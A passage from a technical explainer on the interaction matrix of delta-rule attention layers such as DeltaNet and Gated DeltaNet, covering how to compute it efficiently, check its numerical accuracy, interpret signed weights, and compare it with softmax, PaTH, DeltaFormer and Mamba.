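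The procedure needs the key, write strength and gate of every earlier token. During generation, a model does not keep these values, because the state replaces them, and it does not compute correction matrices. Kimi Delta Attention, as Dborin describes it, processes training data and long prompts in chunks but uses a token-by-token kernel for generation. Computing rows for generated tokens therefore requires saving these values as the model runs. The keys take about 2 MB per head for 4,096 tokens if they are 128-dimensional and stored as 32-bit floats.

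### Many columns from the existing kernel

A column of the matrix gives one token's weight in every later output. The existing kernel can compute columns without new code if we keep the real queries, keys, write strengths and gates but replace the values with one-hot vectors. If token $j$ has its 1 in coordinate $c$ and no other token uses that coordinate, then coordinate $c$ of the outputs across the sequence is column $j$ of $A$.

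Each run returns one column of the matrix per value dimension. With 128 value dimensions, 4,096 tokens take 32 runs, and the program can process several runs as one batch. Tokens outside the current group get values of zero, so the memory stays empty until the group begins. A run can therefore start at the first token in its group, which saves about half the work.

Several tokens can also share a coordinate, which then outputs the sum of their weights, so one run could cover a whole document divided into 128 passages. However, weights can be negative, so a passage with a total near zero may still contain tokens with large weights that cancel.

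The kernel's backward pass, which computes gradients for training, gives rows of $A$ instead. Since $O=AV$, a gradient $\delta O$ at the outputs becomes $A^\top\delta O$ at the values. If coordinate $c$ of $\delta O$ is 1 at position $t$ and 0 at every other position, then coordinate $c$ of the gradient at the values is row $t$ of $A$. A single backward pass can therefore return 128 rows, one for each coordinate. *Reading Notes*, a guide to the DeltaNet code in the flash-linear-attention library, describes this pass step by step. The last step, from pseudo-values to values, should use the transpose of the chunk's inverse, which the guide's formula omits.

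### Cost and memory

The table gives approximate numbers of additions and multiplications for one head with 4,096 tokens ($L$), 128 key and value dimensions ($d$) and 64-token chunks ($C$).

| Result | Method | Growth | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last row | Backward over tokens | $Ld$ | 2.1 million |
| Whole matrix | Backward over tokens, every row | $L^2d$ | 4.3 billion |
| Whole matrix | Backward over chunks | $L^2(d+C)$ | 5.5 billion |
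| Whole matrix | One-hot values | $L^2(d+C)$ | 24 billion |
| Whole matrix | Full triangular inverse | $L^3$ | 50 billion |

With the full inverse, computing $T$ takes about 23 billion operations, and multiplying $T$ by the masked query-key matrix takes about as many again. A modern GPU can do both in well under a second at this length, but at 32,768 tokens the full inverse takes about 70 times as many operations as the sweep over chunks.

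The number of operations is only a rough guide to speed. Going token by token takes the fewest operations, but they are small vector steps, which graphics processors handle inefficiently. The sweep over chunks uses matrix products, so it is probably the best choice for a program that often needs the whole matrix. Using one-hot values takes more operations because every run repeats the work on the keys, but it is the easiest option for occasional use.

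Memory is a more serious limit than arithmetic. A 4,096×4,096 matrix of 32-bit floats takes up about 67 MB, 1,024 times as much as the same head's 128×128 state. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (Tumma, Loo and Rus, 2026) compared delta-rule models with 340 million parameters, 24 layers and eight heads per layer. The 192 interaction matrices of such a model take up 12.9 GB, while its parameters, also stored as 32-bit floats, take up about 1.4 GB. Leaving out the zeros above the diagonal halves the memory needed for the matrices, but it still grows with the square of the sequence length. At 32,768 tokens, the full matrices take up 825 GB.

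It is therefore usually better to store the queries, keys and write strengths and compute rows as needed. For the 340-million-parameter model and 4,096 tokens, these inputs take up about 0.8 GB.

### Checking the result

The basic test is to multiply the finished matrix by the layer's values and compare the product with the kernel's output. The comparison should use the recurrence's output before the DeltaNet layer normalizes it, because normalization would hide an error that multiplies the whole matrix by a constant. A wrong matrix can still give the right product for one text's values, but it is very unlikely to do so for random values, so the test should use those too.

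Dborin scales the query in Kimi Delta Attention by $d^{-1/2}$, where $d$ is the key dimension. Leaving out this factor makes every weight $\sqrt{d}$ times too large, or about 11 times when $d = 128$. The ranking of tokens within a head stays the same, so the mistake may not be obvious from a plot.

A mistake in key normalization also distorts the pattern of weights. vLLM's gated kernel has an option to scale queries and keys to unit length internally, and when it is on, the recurrence uses the scaled vectors rather than the ones passed to the kernel. For example, if a raw key has length 2 and the write strength is 0.5, the transition matrix should halve the old content along that key, but a matrix built from the raw key multiplies that content by −1.

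According to *Reading Notes*, the flash-linear-attention library uses the name `A` for each chunk's inverse $(I+G)^{-1}$, not for the interaction matrix.

To measure rounding error, Sobczyk and colleagues inverted delta-rule matrices built from random keys in three number formats and compared the results with double-precision inverses. In 32-bit floats, most methods were accurate almost to the limit of the format. With float16 inputs, they kept three to four correct digits. They were less accurate with bfloat16, another 16-bit format, because it stores fewer significant digits.

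The choice of algorithm can matter more than the number format. One fast method sums the series $I-G+G^2-\cdots$ by repeatedly squaring $G$. Its results were acceptable for 16 tokens but completely wrong for 64 and 128, even in 32-bit floats. The powers of $G$ can be enormous even though the inverse is not, so the method relies on huge numbers cancelling almost exactly. If 64 tokens had the same key and wrote at full strength, the largest entry of $G^{32}$ would be about $5\times10^{17}$, while no entry of the inverse would exceed 1.

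vLLM's code avoids this by inverting 16×16 blocks and merging them with full 32-bit products, although it may round the result to a shorter format when storing it. Precision can also depend on a setting. In a version of the inversion code published by Huawei (2025), full precision is the default and the alternatives include TF32, a faster format with fewer digits.

A step of *iterative refinement* can often correct an inverse that is too inaccurate. The program multiplies the approximate inverse $Y$ by $I+G$, subtracts the product from the identity to get a remainder $R$, and replaces $Y$ with $Y+RY$. In Sobczyk and colleagues' tests, one such step made a fast method that had been two to three digits less accurate than the others about as accurate as them.

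Benchmark scores are not a sensitive test of the inverse, because a model can answer most exam questions correctly even when the inverse gives poor values for individual weights. Sobczyk and colleagues also tried an iterative method that gets closer to the inverse with each round. After six rounds, the error was still substantial, but Qwen3-Next scored 81.6% on MMLU, only 3.8 points less than after twelve rounds.

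A more direct test is to compute a few rows with the backward procedure in double precision and compare them with the same rows from the one-hot method. The backward procedure uses no inverse, while the one-hot method includes all the kernel's rounding errors. If both use the same recorded queries, keys, write strengths and gates, the difference between their results measures the kernel's numerical error in the weights. Absolute differences are more informative here than relative ones, because rounding alone can change the sign of a weight close to zero.

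## What the entries mean and how they differ from softmax weights

In softmax attention, each token stores its own value, so one matrix shows both which stored entries an output reads and whose values it contains. In a delta-rule layer, a token stores a pseudo-value, which can include parts of many earlier values. This requires two matrices, one showing which pseudo-values an output reads and another showing which tokens' original values it contains.

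### Read, correction and interaction matrices

Someone could reasonably plot any of the three matrices in the formula $A=(QK^\top\odot M)\,T$ as "the attention" of a delta-rule head: the *read matrix* $R=QK^\top\odot M$, the matrix $T$, or their product $A$. The table gives the third row of each matrix in the three-token example with $\beta=1$, for two different queries at token 3.

| Matrix | What an entry gives | Query (1, 0) | Query (0, 1) |
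|---|---|---|---|
| Read, $R_{ti}$ | How strongly output $t$ reads what token $i$ wrote | [1, 0.6, 1] | [0, 0.8, 0] |
| Correction, $T_{ij}$ | How much of token $j$'s value is in what token $i$ wrote | [−0.64, −0.6, 1] | [−0.64, −0.6, 1] |
| Interaction, $A_{tj}$ | How much of token $j$'s value is in output $t$ | [0, 0, 1] | [−0.48, 0.8, 0] |

With the query $(1,0)$, the output reads all three entries in memory. The tokens wrote 10, 14 and 11.6, and $10+0.6\times14+11.6=30$, which is exactly the third token's value. The output would therefore appear to draw on all three tokens in a plot of the read matrix, but only on the third in a plot of the interaction matrix. Both plots are correct, because the read matrix weights what the tokens wrote and the interaction matrix weights their values.

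Wen, Shi and colleagues add a delta-rule correction to ordinary attention, and they distinguish a read side from a write side. The read matrix determines where a token reads, and the write matrix determines which part of each value is new compared with the past. They use the letter $A$ only for the read matrix. Their motivating case is repetitive text. If two tokens carry nearly the same information, ordinary attention can only reweight the two copies, while a layer with a write side stores the second copy as a small difference from the first.

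An entry of the interaction matrix describes how the output depends on a token's value when all keys are held fixed. This can differ from the effect of removing the token, because the entry does not measure how much the token changed the memory. Suppose two tokens have the same key and the same value, 10, and both write at full strength. The second token's write error is zero, so it adds nothing to memory. Its weight in the matrix is still 1, and the first token's is 0, because if the second value had been 12, the memory would now return 12.

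Wen and colleagues argue that a layer with both sides is more than attention with signed weights. In DeltaNet, at least, the pattern of signs is constrained. Every row of $A$ combines rows of the same $T$, so a correction made by one token affects every output that reads that token's entry.

### Chains of key overlaps

The finite series for the inverse splits each correction into separate terms. For $t>j$,

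$$T_{tj}=\beta_j\Big(-G_{tj}+\sum_{j<i<t}G_{ti}G_{ij}-\sum_{j<i<m<t}G_{tm}G_{mi}G_{ij}+\cdots\Big),$$

where $G_{ti}=\beta_t\,k_t^\top k_i$ as before. Each term is a chain of key overlaps that starts at token $j$, stops at some of the tokens in between and ends at token $t$, like the two chains worth −1 and 0.36 that add up to −0.64 in the three-token example.

A chain is a choice of which tokens to stop at. With $N$ tokens in between, there are $\binom{N}{m}$ chains with $m$ stops and $2^N$ chains altogether. Sobczyk and colleagues use the same binomial count to show how large the powers of a triangular matrix can become. The read matrix adds more chains because the output can read the last entry in any of them, so a weight $A_{tj}$ is a sum over $2^{t-j}$ chains. For the query $(1,0)$ in the example, token 1's weight is zero, the sum of four chains: a direct read (1), a read through token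 2 (−0.36), a read through token 3 (−1) and a read through both (0.36).

This is a problem for circuit analysis, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by finding the components and paths that produce it. A softmax head has one path from each source token to each output, and there are more only when an analyst combines heads or layers. In a single delta-rule head, a source 20 tokens back has about a million paths to the output.

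The chains also cancel, so looking only at the largest ones does not help much. Suppose 102 tokens write at full strength and every pair of keys overlaps by 0.1, which is possible with 128-dimensional keys. Between the first and last tokens, the chains with nine stops add up to about +190 and those with ten stops to about −173. The absolute values of all the chains sum to about 1,378, but the actual entry of $T$ is $-0.1\times0.9^{100}$, or about −0.000003. Adding up only the chains with nine or fewer stops would therefore not approximate the entry.

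In the same example, each token in between multiplies the entry by another 0.9, which is why the entries of the inverse tend to be largest near the diagonal. Zhang, Ren and colleagues, in *When Good Enough Is Optimal*, use this concentration to speed up the inversion. They cut the series off early, mask part of the result and correct the remaining error in a separate step, and Qwen3.5 models maintain their accuracy. The method helps less with explaining the matrix, because the correction step combines the effects of chains without listing them individually.

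Grouping chains by the tokens they pass through is more practical. All the chains from token $j$ to output $t$ that stop at token $m$ add up to

$$T_{mj}\,\frac{A_{tm}}{\beta_m},$$

which takes one multiplication and one division once the two matrices are available. This is the amount by which token $m$'s erasing changed the weight of token $j$. For the query $(1,0)$ in the example, the chains through token 3 add up to $-0.64\times1$. Without token 3's erasing, token 1 would therefore have a weight of 0.64 instead of 0, as it did in the two-token example. The groups overlap, since one chain can stop at several tokens, so their totals should not be added together.

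### How the weights differ from softmax weights

Softmax weights are never negative, but entries of the interaction matrix can be. A negative entry means that the output contains some of a token's value with a minus sign. This can happen because the query has a negative dot product with the token's key, as in linear attention, or because a later token subtracted part of the value when it wrote to the state. The weight of −0.48 on token 1 for the query $(0,1)$ comes entirely from such a subtraction, since that query is orthogonal to token 1's key.

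Negative weights can come from negative overlap between a query and a key or from delta-rule corrections, and the choice of key function affects how common each source is. Schlag and colleagues' original DeltaNet used a function whose output is never negative, so queries and keys could not overlap negatively and all negative weights came from corrections. Yang and colleagues switched to SiLU, which can dip slightly below zero, so both sources can occur in their version.

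Rows of the interaction matrix also have no fixed sum. A row's sum is the output the head would give if every token's value were 1. Softmax attention always returns 1 in that case because its output is a weighted average of the values. In the example, the delta rule returns 1 for the query $(1,0)$ and 0.32 for the query $(0,1)$. In the two-token example, the sum was 1.24.

There is still a limit on a row as a whole, but it applies to the squares of the weights. In the backward procedure for a single row, with unit-length keys, the step at token $j$ reduces the squared length of the remaining vector $g$ by $\beta_j(2-\beta_j)(k_j^\top g)^2$. The squared weight recorded at that step is $\beta_j^2(k_j^\top g)^2$, which is no larger as long as $\beta_j\le1$. Adding up all the steps gives

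$$\sum_{j\le t}A_{tj}^2\le\lVert q_t\rVert^2 .$$

For a unit-length query, the squares therefore sum to at most 1. In the row $[-0.48,\;0.8,\;0]$ they sum to 0.87, and the remaining 0.13 is the squared length of the part of the query left at the end. The weights behave more like the coordinates of a vector than like shares of a total. Their absolute values can add up to as much as $\sqrt t$, or 64 for 4,096 tokens.

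With unit-length queries and keys, each weight also has its own limit, $|A_{tj}|\le\beta_j$, because no transition matrix can lengthen the query. A token with a write strength of 0.1 can't have a weight above 0.1 in any later output, however well a query matches its key. The decay gates of later tokens lower the limit further. Softmax has no such limit for individual tokens, so a token's weight can approach 1 in any row where its dot product with the query is far enough above the others.

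Other tokens affect token $j$'s weight differently in the two layers. In softmax attention, the ratio of two weights in a row is $\exp\big((k_i-k_j)^\top q_t\big)$, which depends only on the two keys and the query. Other tokens change the denominator, which scales all the weights in the row by the same factor. In the delta rule, a token $m$ between $j$ and $t$ can shrink token $j$'s weight, bring it to zero or reverse its sign without changing the weights of tokens after $m$. Tokens before $j$ do not appear in the formula for $A_{tj}$. They can affect it only through earlier parts of the model that help determine the queries, keys and write strengths.

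Finally, any block of the interaction matrix below and to the left of a cut has rank at most the key dimension, a limit that softmax does not share. Matrices with this kind of limit are called *semiseparable*, and *Log-Linear Attention* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the structure makes fast training possible. Suppose a text repeats a passage of 2,048 different tokens, and each token in the second copy should attend only to its counterpart in the first. This pattern forms a block of rank 2,048. A delta-rule head with 128-dimensional keys cannot produce it, but a softmax head can come as close as needed by scaling up the dot products.

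Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, attribute this to the exponential. The exponential of a dot product equals a dot product between infinite-dimensional vectors, which makes keys that overlap in the original space much easier to separate. For random keys and values, they calculate that the noise in a linear memory is proportional to the number of stored pairs divided by the key dimension. With the exponential, the dimension needed for accurate recall grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of pairs.

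In small 12-layer models trained with different numbers of heads, linear attention improved when a single wide head replaced many narrow ones, whereas softmax attention got worse. This fits the idea that key dimension is the scarcer resource in linear layers, though the experiment did not include the delta rule.

Guo and colleagues loosen the rank limit with a log-linear version of Gated DeltaNet. It divides the past into segments that are short for recent tokens and long for old ones, with at most 14 segments for 4,096 tokens. Each segment has its own state, and each output weights the states separately. The rank limit then applies to each segment rather than to the entire past.

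### Heatmaps and rollout

These differences matter when someone uses the interaction matrix with tools designed for softmax attention. Heatmap code often expects numbers between 0 and 1, and the easy fix is to take absolute values. For the query $(0,1)$, this turns the weights into $[0.48,\;0.8,\;0]$, which would give an output of 20.8 instead of 11.2. The plot would show token 1 as a substantial contributor but not that raising its value lowers the output.

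Dividing each row by its sum can be worse. The row $[-0.48,\;0.8,\;0]$ sums to 0.32 and becomes $[-1.5,\;2.5,\;0]$. The opposite query, $(0,-1)$, gives the row $[0.48,\;-0.8,\;0]$, which sums to −0.32 and rescales to the same row, even though one output is 11.2 and the other −11.2. The rescaled weights also become arbitrarily large as a row sum approaches zero.

Dividing by the sum of absolute values avoids both problems but makes a head with almost no output look as active as one with a strong output. This may be acceptable for some purposes, because DeltaNet later normalizes each head's output, which removes much of the difference in size. A safer default is a colour scale centred on zero with the same range for every row. If the queries and keys have unit length and the write strengths are at most 1, a range of −1 to 1 covers every entry.

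*Rollout* is a method for tracing information across layers by multiplying their attention matrices. It usually averages each matrix with the identity first, to represent the residual connection that carries each token's vector past the layer unchanged. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) proves that for softmax attention, where every row of every matrix sums to one, an entry of the product is the total weight of all the paths from one token to another through the layers. The rows of the product also sum to one, so we can read each as a probability distribution over source tokens.

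The interaction matrix can have negative entries, and its rows need not sum to one. Averaging each layer's matrix with the identity and multiplying the results across layers compounds the row sums. If every row in a 24-layer model summed to 1.24, the averaged rows would sum to 1.12, and the rows of the product would sum to about 15. If every row summed to 0.32, the rows of the product would sum to about 0.00005. The product would mostly reflect whether row sums happened to be a little above or below one.

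Negative weights cause a further problem for rollout. The model transforms the vectors between layers, so subtractions in two successive layers may affect unrelated features. Rollout still multiplies two weights of −0.48 to get +0.23, as if the second layer had undone the first layer's subtraction. It ignores these transformations for softmax attention too, but nonnegative weights cannot cancel.

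*DeltaTrace* (2026) avoids multiplying token matrices by working backward through Gated DeltaNet's actual operations to produce signed scores for the input tokens. It starts at a readout and passes contributions back through each memory update to the previous state, the value, the key and both gates, and then to the input embeddings. Because it compares the input with a reference input, there are two ways to split each change in a readout, and it averages them in a single backward pass. Unlike the interaction matrix, this method also counts a token's influence through its key and gates.

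### PaTH attention and DeltaFormer

Two recent designs combine softmax with the algebra of the delta rule, and their matrices have a mixture of the properties above. *PaTH Attention* (2025) starts from position encoding, the part of a transformer that represents word order. The usual method, RoPE, rotates queries and keys so that each dot product depends on the distance between two tokens but not on the words in between. PaTH replaces the fixed rotation with a product of matrices computed from those words:

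$$a_{tj}\propto\exp\big(k_j^\top H_{j+1}\cdots H_t\,q_t\big),\qquad H_s=I-\beta_s w_s w_s^\top .$$

PaTH puts the unrolled delta rule inside a softmax, with three differences: the vector $w_s$ is separate from the key, $\beta_s$ ranges from 0 to 2, and the source token's write strength does not appear in front of $k_j$. If $w_s$ equaled $k_s$, the exponent would be $A_{tj}/\beta_j$, so PaTH would apply a softmax to an interaction matrix with each column divided by its write strength. As before, a UT transform produces the full matrix of exponents, and the training algorithm goes backward through the text block by block.

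During generation, PaTH keeps every past key in a cache and multiplies all of them by $H_t$ when token $t$ arrives, so each token changes the keys of earlier tokens but not their values. PaTH's attention weights are positive and sum to one, so heatmaps and rollout are as usable as they are for ordinary attention. An erased token still receives some weight, because erasing brings its exponent to zero and $\exp(0)=1$ before normalization.

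PaTH needs a growing cache, but one layer with two heads can, in theory, solve state-tracking problems that a standard transformer of fixed depth cannot solve if a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity is true. In language modelling tests with 760 million parameters, PaTH did better than RoPE and an attention variant with forget gates.

DeltaFormer, which Zhong and colleagues propose, takes the opposite approach and corrects the values before an attention-style read:

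$$u_t=\alpha_t v_t-\beta_t\sum_{i<t}\kappa_1(k_i,w_t)\,u_i,\qquad o_t=\sum_{i\le t}\kappa_2(k_i,q_t)\,u_i .$$

$\alpha_t$ scales the new value and is not a decay gate, while $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are functions that measure overlap. DeltaFormer reduces to ordinary attention when $\beta_t=0$, $\alpha_t=1$ and $\kappa_2$ is a softmax, and to DeltaNet when both functions are dot products, $w_t=k_t$ and $\alpha_t=\beta_t$. Zhong and colleagues set $\alpha_t=1$, which matches DeltaNet only at full write strength ($\beta_t=1$). DeltaFormer therefore has a read matrix, a correction matrix and a product of the two, just as DeltaNet does. The product can have negative entries even when the read matrix is a softmax matrix.

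The table compares the entries for the three-token example, using the query $(0,1)$, write strengths of 1 and unscaled dot products. PaTH uses the keys as its $w$ vectors, and DeltaFormer combines a softmax read with DeltaNet's correction matrix.

| Layer | Weight of 10 | Weight of 20 | Weight of 30 | Row sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 16 |
| Delta rule | −0.48 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 | 11.2 |
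| Softmax attention | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 1 | 20 |
| PaTH | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 1 | 21.0 |
| DeltaFormer | −0.23 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 12.5 |

In PaTH, token 2's erasure makes token 1's weight smaller than it would be in softmax attention, but the weight stays positive. In DeltaFormer, the weight can be negative because the subtraction happens in the values, outside the softmax.

Zhong and colleagues tested DeltaFormer on tracking five objects through a series of swaps and reporting which one is in the first position. A single layer with a suitable $\kappa_1$ reached 100% accuracy, while ordinary transformers did worse even with more layers. In a harder test with 128-dimensional keys, performance with a plain dot product deteriorated badly as the number of objects rose above 128. It deteriorated less with a rounded dot product, which again suggests that a linear memory has limited capacity.

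The correction is also more sensitive to errors than the read matrix. An error in the read matrix enters the output once, while the inverse can magnify an error in the overlaps twice. In DeltaNet, unit-length keys limit how large the inverse gets. With an unscaled exponential for $\kappa_1$, a unit-length key overlaps with itself by $e\approx2.72$, so each rewrite at full strength multiplies the old content at that key by −1.72 instead of 0. Normalizing the overlaps prevents this growth, but it made the exponential version less accurate in the swapping task.

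### Can the outputs identify the matrix?

The last difference concerns uniqueness. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) calls a head's attention weights *identifiable* if no other weights the head could produce would give the same output from the same values. Identifiability is harder to achieve in long texts. If an output can draw on $t$ tokens and the values have $d_v$ dimensions, its row of weights can change in at least $t-d_v$ independent ways without changing the output. For the last of 4,096 tokens, with 128 value dimensions, that is at least 3,968 ways.

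This affects the interaction matrix as much as any other. In the three-token example, adding $[0.48,\;-0.24,\;0]$ to the row $[-0.48,\;0.8,\;0]$ gives $[0,\;0.56,\;0]$. The output is still 11.2, but token 1 no longer seems to contribute to it. The delta rule's constraints, such as the limits on rank and on individual weights, rule out some of the alternatives, but probably not all.

One response is to remove the part of each row that has no effect on the output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) calls the remainder *effective attention*. In the model it examines, which has 64 value dimensions per head, raw and effective attention are identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverge as texts get longer. In the middle layers, the raw weights peak at the marker that separates two pieces of text, but the effective weights do not.

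Effective attention weights are no longer probabilities, and *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection to fix this. The delta rule's weights were never probabilities, so this objection does not apply to them. A more serious problem is that effective weights can be nonzero for a token that contributes nothing to the output. For the row $[-0.48,\;0.8,\;0]$ and the values 10, 20 and 30, the effective weights are $[0.08,\;0.16,\;0.24]$. They give the right output, but the largest weight goes to token 3, whose true weight is zero. With a single value dimension, effective weights are always proportional to the values. More dimensions make the distortion less extreme, but it can still occur.

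Someone with access to the model can compute the interaction matrix from the queries, keys, write strengths and gates, without using the values, so none of this affects them.

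## How the matrix compares with those of Mamba and other gated recurrences

Any recurrent layer whose state is linear in the values has an interaction matrix, and unrolling the recurrence gives its entries. The layers differ in how a stored value can change before it is read. In Mamba the value only decays, while in DeltaNet later tokens can subtract it, depending on how their keys overlap with its key. Most newer layers do both, and how they combine the two determines whether the matrix splits into a decay part and a correction part.

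### Mamba's matrices

Mamba, a recurrent layer from 2023, keeps a separate memory for each coordinate, or *channel*, of its input. A channel's input at token $t$ is a single number $x_t$, and its memory $h_t$ is a vector of $N$ numbers:

$$h_t=\bar A_t\,h_{t-1}+\bar B_t\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t\,h_t .$$

$\bar A_t$ is a diagonal matrix of decays (not to be confused with the interaction matrix $A$), the column $\bar B_t$ distributes the input over the memory, and the row $C_t$ reads it. All three depend on the token. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled this recurrence from an empty memory. The weight of input $j$ in output $t$ is

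$$\tilde\alpha_{tj}=C_t\Big(\prod_{s=j+1}^{t}\bar A_s\Big)\bar B_j=\sum_{m=1}^{N}C_t[m]\Big(\prod_{s=j+1}^{t}\bar A_s[m]\Big)\bar B_j[m].$$

$C_t$ corresponds to the query, $\bar B_j$ to the key and $x_j$ to the value. Each decay is $\exp(\Delta_s a_m)$, where $\Delta_s$ is a positive step size computed from token $s$ and $a_m$ is a trained negative number, so every decay is between 0 and 1. The step size also multiplies $\bar B_s$, so a token with a large step size is written to the state more strongly and makes older tokens fade faster. The formula above is a better starting point for an implementation than some of the simplified versions later in the paper, which have the trained number outside the exponential and would make weights grow with distance.

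Mamba has one such matrix per channel, and each is a sum of $N$ simpler ones. Ali and colleagues compare a small Mamba-based vision model with 384 channels to a transformer of similar size with three attention heads per layer. At 4,096 tokens, the 384 matrices for a single layer would take up about 26 GB as 32-bit floats. The matrices resemble each other, since only the step sizes and the trained decay rates vary between channels.

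Ali and colleagues average the matrices over channels to get a single matrix per layer. The average may not reproduce the output of any one channel, and weights of opposite sign can cancel. A DeltaNet head doesn't need this averaging, because each weight applies to all coordinates of the value.

Mamba-2 is closer to DeltaNet in this respect. It uses a single decay $\alpha_t$ for the whole state of a head:

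$$S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}+v_tk_t^\top,\qquad A_{tj}=(\alpha_{j+1}\cdots\alpha_t)\;k_j^\top q_t .$$

This gives one matrix per head, with linear attention's weights multiplied by the decays of all the tokens after $j$.

### What the tokens in between can do

In Mamba-2, the tokens between $j$ and $t$ can only shrink token $j$'s weight. Their keys do not affect the weight, and the dot product $k_j^\top q_t$ determines its sign. Each token shrinks the weights of all earlier tokens by the same factor, so the layer can't forget one association and keep the others.

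A delta-rule transition can do more than scale a token's weight because it changes the query's direction as well as its length. With the two keys from before, $k_1=(1,0)$ and $k_2=(0.6,\,0.8)$, and a second-token query of $(0.28,\,0.96)$, the first token's weight in linear attention is the query's dot product with $k_1$, which is 0.28. A Mamba-2 decay of 0.5 would reduce this weight to 0.14. In DeltaNet with write strengths of 1, token 2 removes the query's component along $k_2$, which leaves about $(-0.28,\,0.21)$, so the first token's weight becomes about −0.28. If token 2's write strength were about 0.5, the weight would be almost zero.

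The original Mamba is less clear-cut. Each weight is a sum of $N$ terms, and decay can only shrink each term, but the terms can have different signs and decay at different rates. Suppose two terms start at 1 and −0.8, for a total of 0.2, and one decays twice as fast as the other. When the slower term has halved, the faster one has shrunk to a quarter of its starting value. The total is then −0.15 if the positive term decays faster, or 0.3 if the negative term does. A weight in Mamba can therefore change sign or grow as more tokens pass, even though Mamba has no delta-rule correction.

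According to *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026), Mamba-3 also rotates its keys by angles that depend on the tokens and writes each value partly at its own step and partly at the next. The rotations can reverse the sign of a weight in the matrix, but the layer never reads its memory before writing, so it cannot subtract what is stored at a particular key.

### An interaction term and a mask

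Guo and colleagues write the matrices of many such layers in a common form, as an interaction term multiplied entry by entry by a mask. With $A^0$ for the interaction term and $\Gamma$ for the mask,

$$A=A^0\odot\Gamma .$$

Their notation uses $\mathbf A$ for the interaction term, $\mathbf M$ for the mask and $\mathbf P$ for the product. The table gives five layers in this form, where $M$ is still the plain causal mask. RetNet is an older recurrent layer with a fixed decay that does not depend on the text.

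| Layer | Interaction term $A^0$ | Mask entry $\Gamma_{tj}$ for $j\le t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $QK^\top\odot M$ | 1 |
| RetNet | $QK^\top\odot M$ | $\alpha^{t-j}$ |
| Mamba-2 | $QK^\top\odot M$ | $\alpha_{j+1}\cdots\alpha_t$ |
| DeltaNet | $(QK^\top\odot M)\,T$ | 1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | $(QK^\top\odot M)\,T$ | $\alpha_{j+1}\cdots\alpha_t$ |

The interaction term depends on the tokens' contents, while the mask depends only on the total decay between them. In all these masks, $\Gamma_{tj}=\gamma_t/\gamma_j$, where $\gamma_t$ is the product of all decays up to token $t$, so any block below the diagonal has rank 1. Guo and colleagues point out that this structure makes the layers efficient. With an arbitrary mask, they would take as much compute as softmax attention, even without the softmax.

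The caption of their summary table contains a sign error. With $L$ for a lower-triangular matrix of ones, it gives DeltaNet's interaction term as

$$(QK^\top\odot L)\,\big(I+KK^\top\odot(I-L)\big)^{-1},$$

but the last factor should contain $L-I$, as it does in the main text of the paper. $L-I$ has ones below the diagonal, so $KK^\top\odot(L-I)$ is the matrix $G$ for write strengths of 1. With the sign reversed, each token would add the recalled value to its own value rather than subtract it. In the three-token example with $\beta=1$ and the query $(1,0)$, the weights would be $[2.72,\;1.2,\;1]$ and the output 81.2. The correct output is 30, and even linear attention returns only 52.

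The paper sets $\beta_t=1$ to keep the notation short. A footnote restores $\beta_t$ in the transition but not in front of the new value. The correction matrix $T$ includes $\beta_t$ in both places, so it is the safer starting point.

### Why a scalar gate separates

It is not obvious that Gated DeltaNet belongs in the table. Its decay happens between corrections, and each correction depends on what the memory still holds. Unrolling the gated recurrence gives

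$$A_{tj}=\beta_j\,k_j^\top\,\big[\alpha_{j+1}(I-\beta_{j+1}k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^\top)\big]\cdots\big[\alpha_t(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)\big]\,q_t .$$

Each $\alpha$ is a single number, and a number commutes with every matrix. All the decays can therefore move to the front:

$$A_{tj}=\underbrace{(\alpha_{j+1}\cdots\alpha_t)}_{\Gamma_{tj}}\;\underbrace{\beta_j\,k_j^\top(I-\beta_{j+1}k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^\top)\cdots(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)\,q_t}_{A^0_{tj}} .$$

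The second factor is the corresponding entry of plain DeltaNet's matrix for the same queries, keys and write strengths. Gated DeltaNet's matrix is therefore DeltaNet's matrix multiplied entry by entry by the cumulative decay. On the diagonal, $\Gamma_{tt}=1$ because the product of decays is empty.

The formulas that Yang and colleagues use for training hide this, because they apply the decay in two places. With an empty starting memory,

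$$O=(QK^\top\odot\Gamma)\,\tilde U,\qquad \tilde U=(I+\Gamma\odot G)^{-1}\operatorname{diag}(\beta)\,V .$$

The two masks combine into one because $\Gamma_{ti}\,\Gamma_{ij}=\Gamma_{tj}$. Every chain of key overlaps from token $j$ to output $t$ therefore has the same total decay, whichever tokens it passes through, so the decay factors out of the sum over chains.

We can check this numerically on the three-token example with $\beta=0.5$, the query $(1,0)$, and decays of 0.9 at token 2 and 0.8 at token 3. The ungated weights were $[0.205,\;0.15,\;0.5]$. The mask's third row is $[0.72,\;0.8,\;1]$, so the gated weights are $[0.1476,\;0.12,\;0.5]$ and the output is 18.876. Running the gated recurrence step by step gives the same output. Yang and colleagues print the chunk output formula with the plain mask $M$ in the read factor, but their derivation gives $\Gamma$. Using $M$ here would give 21.314.

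Separating $\Gamma_{tj}$ from $A^0_{tj}$ can show why an old token has a small weight. If $A^0_{tj}$ is large and $\Gamma_{tj}$ is tiny, the gates have decayed the value. If $A^0_{tj}$ is near zero, either later tokens overwrote the value or the query never matched its key, and comparing $A^0_{tj}$ with $k_j^\top q_t$ distinguishes these cases. Positive gates cannot change the sign of any weight. However, a model trained without gates would have a different matrix from $A^0$, because it would have learned different keys and write strengths.

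Programs should compute each mask entry by adding up the logarithms of the gates between the two tokens and exponentiating the result, because the shortcut $\gamma_t/\gamma_j$ fails on long texts. With a gate of 0.9 at every token, $\gamma$ rounds to zero in 32-bit floats after about 1,000 tokens. The ratio for two neighbouring tokens is then zero divided by zero, although the true entry is 0.9.

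### Write strengths up to 2

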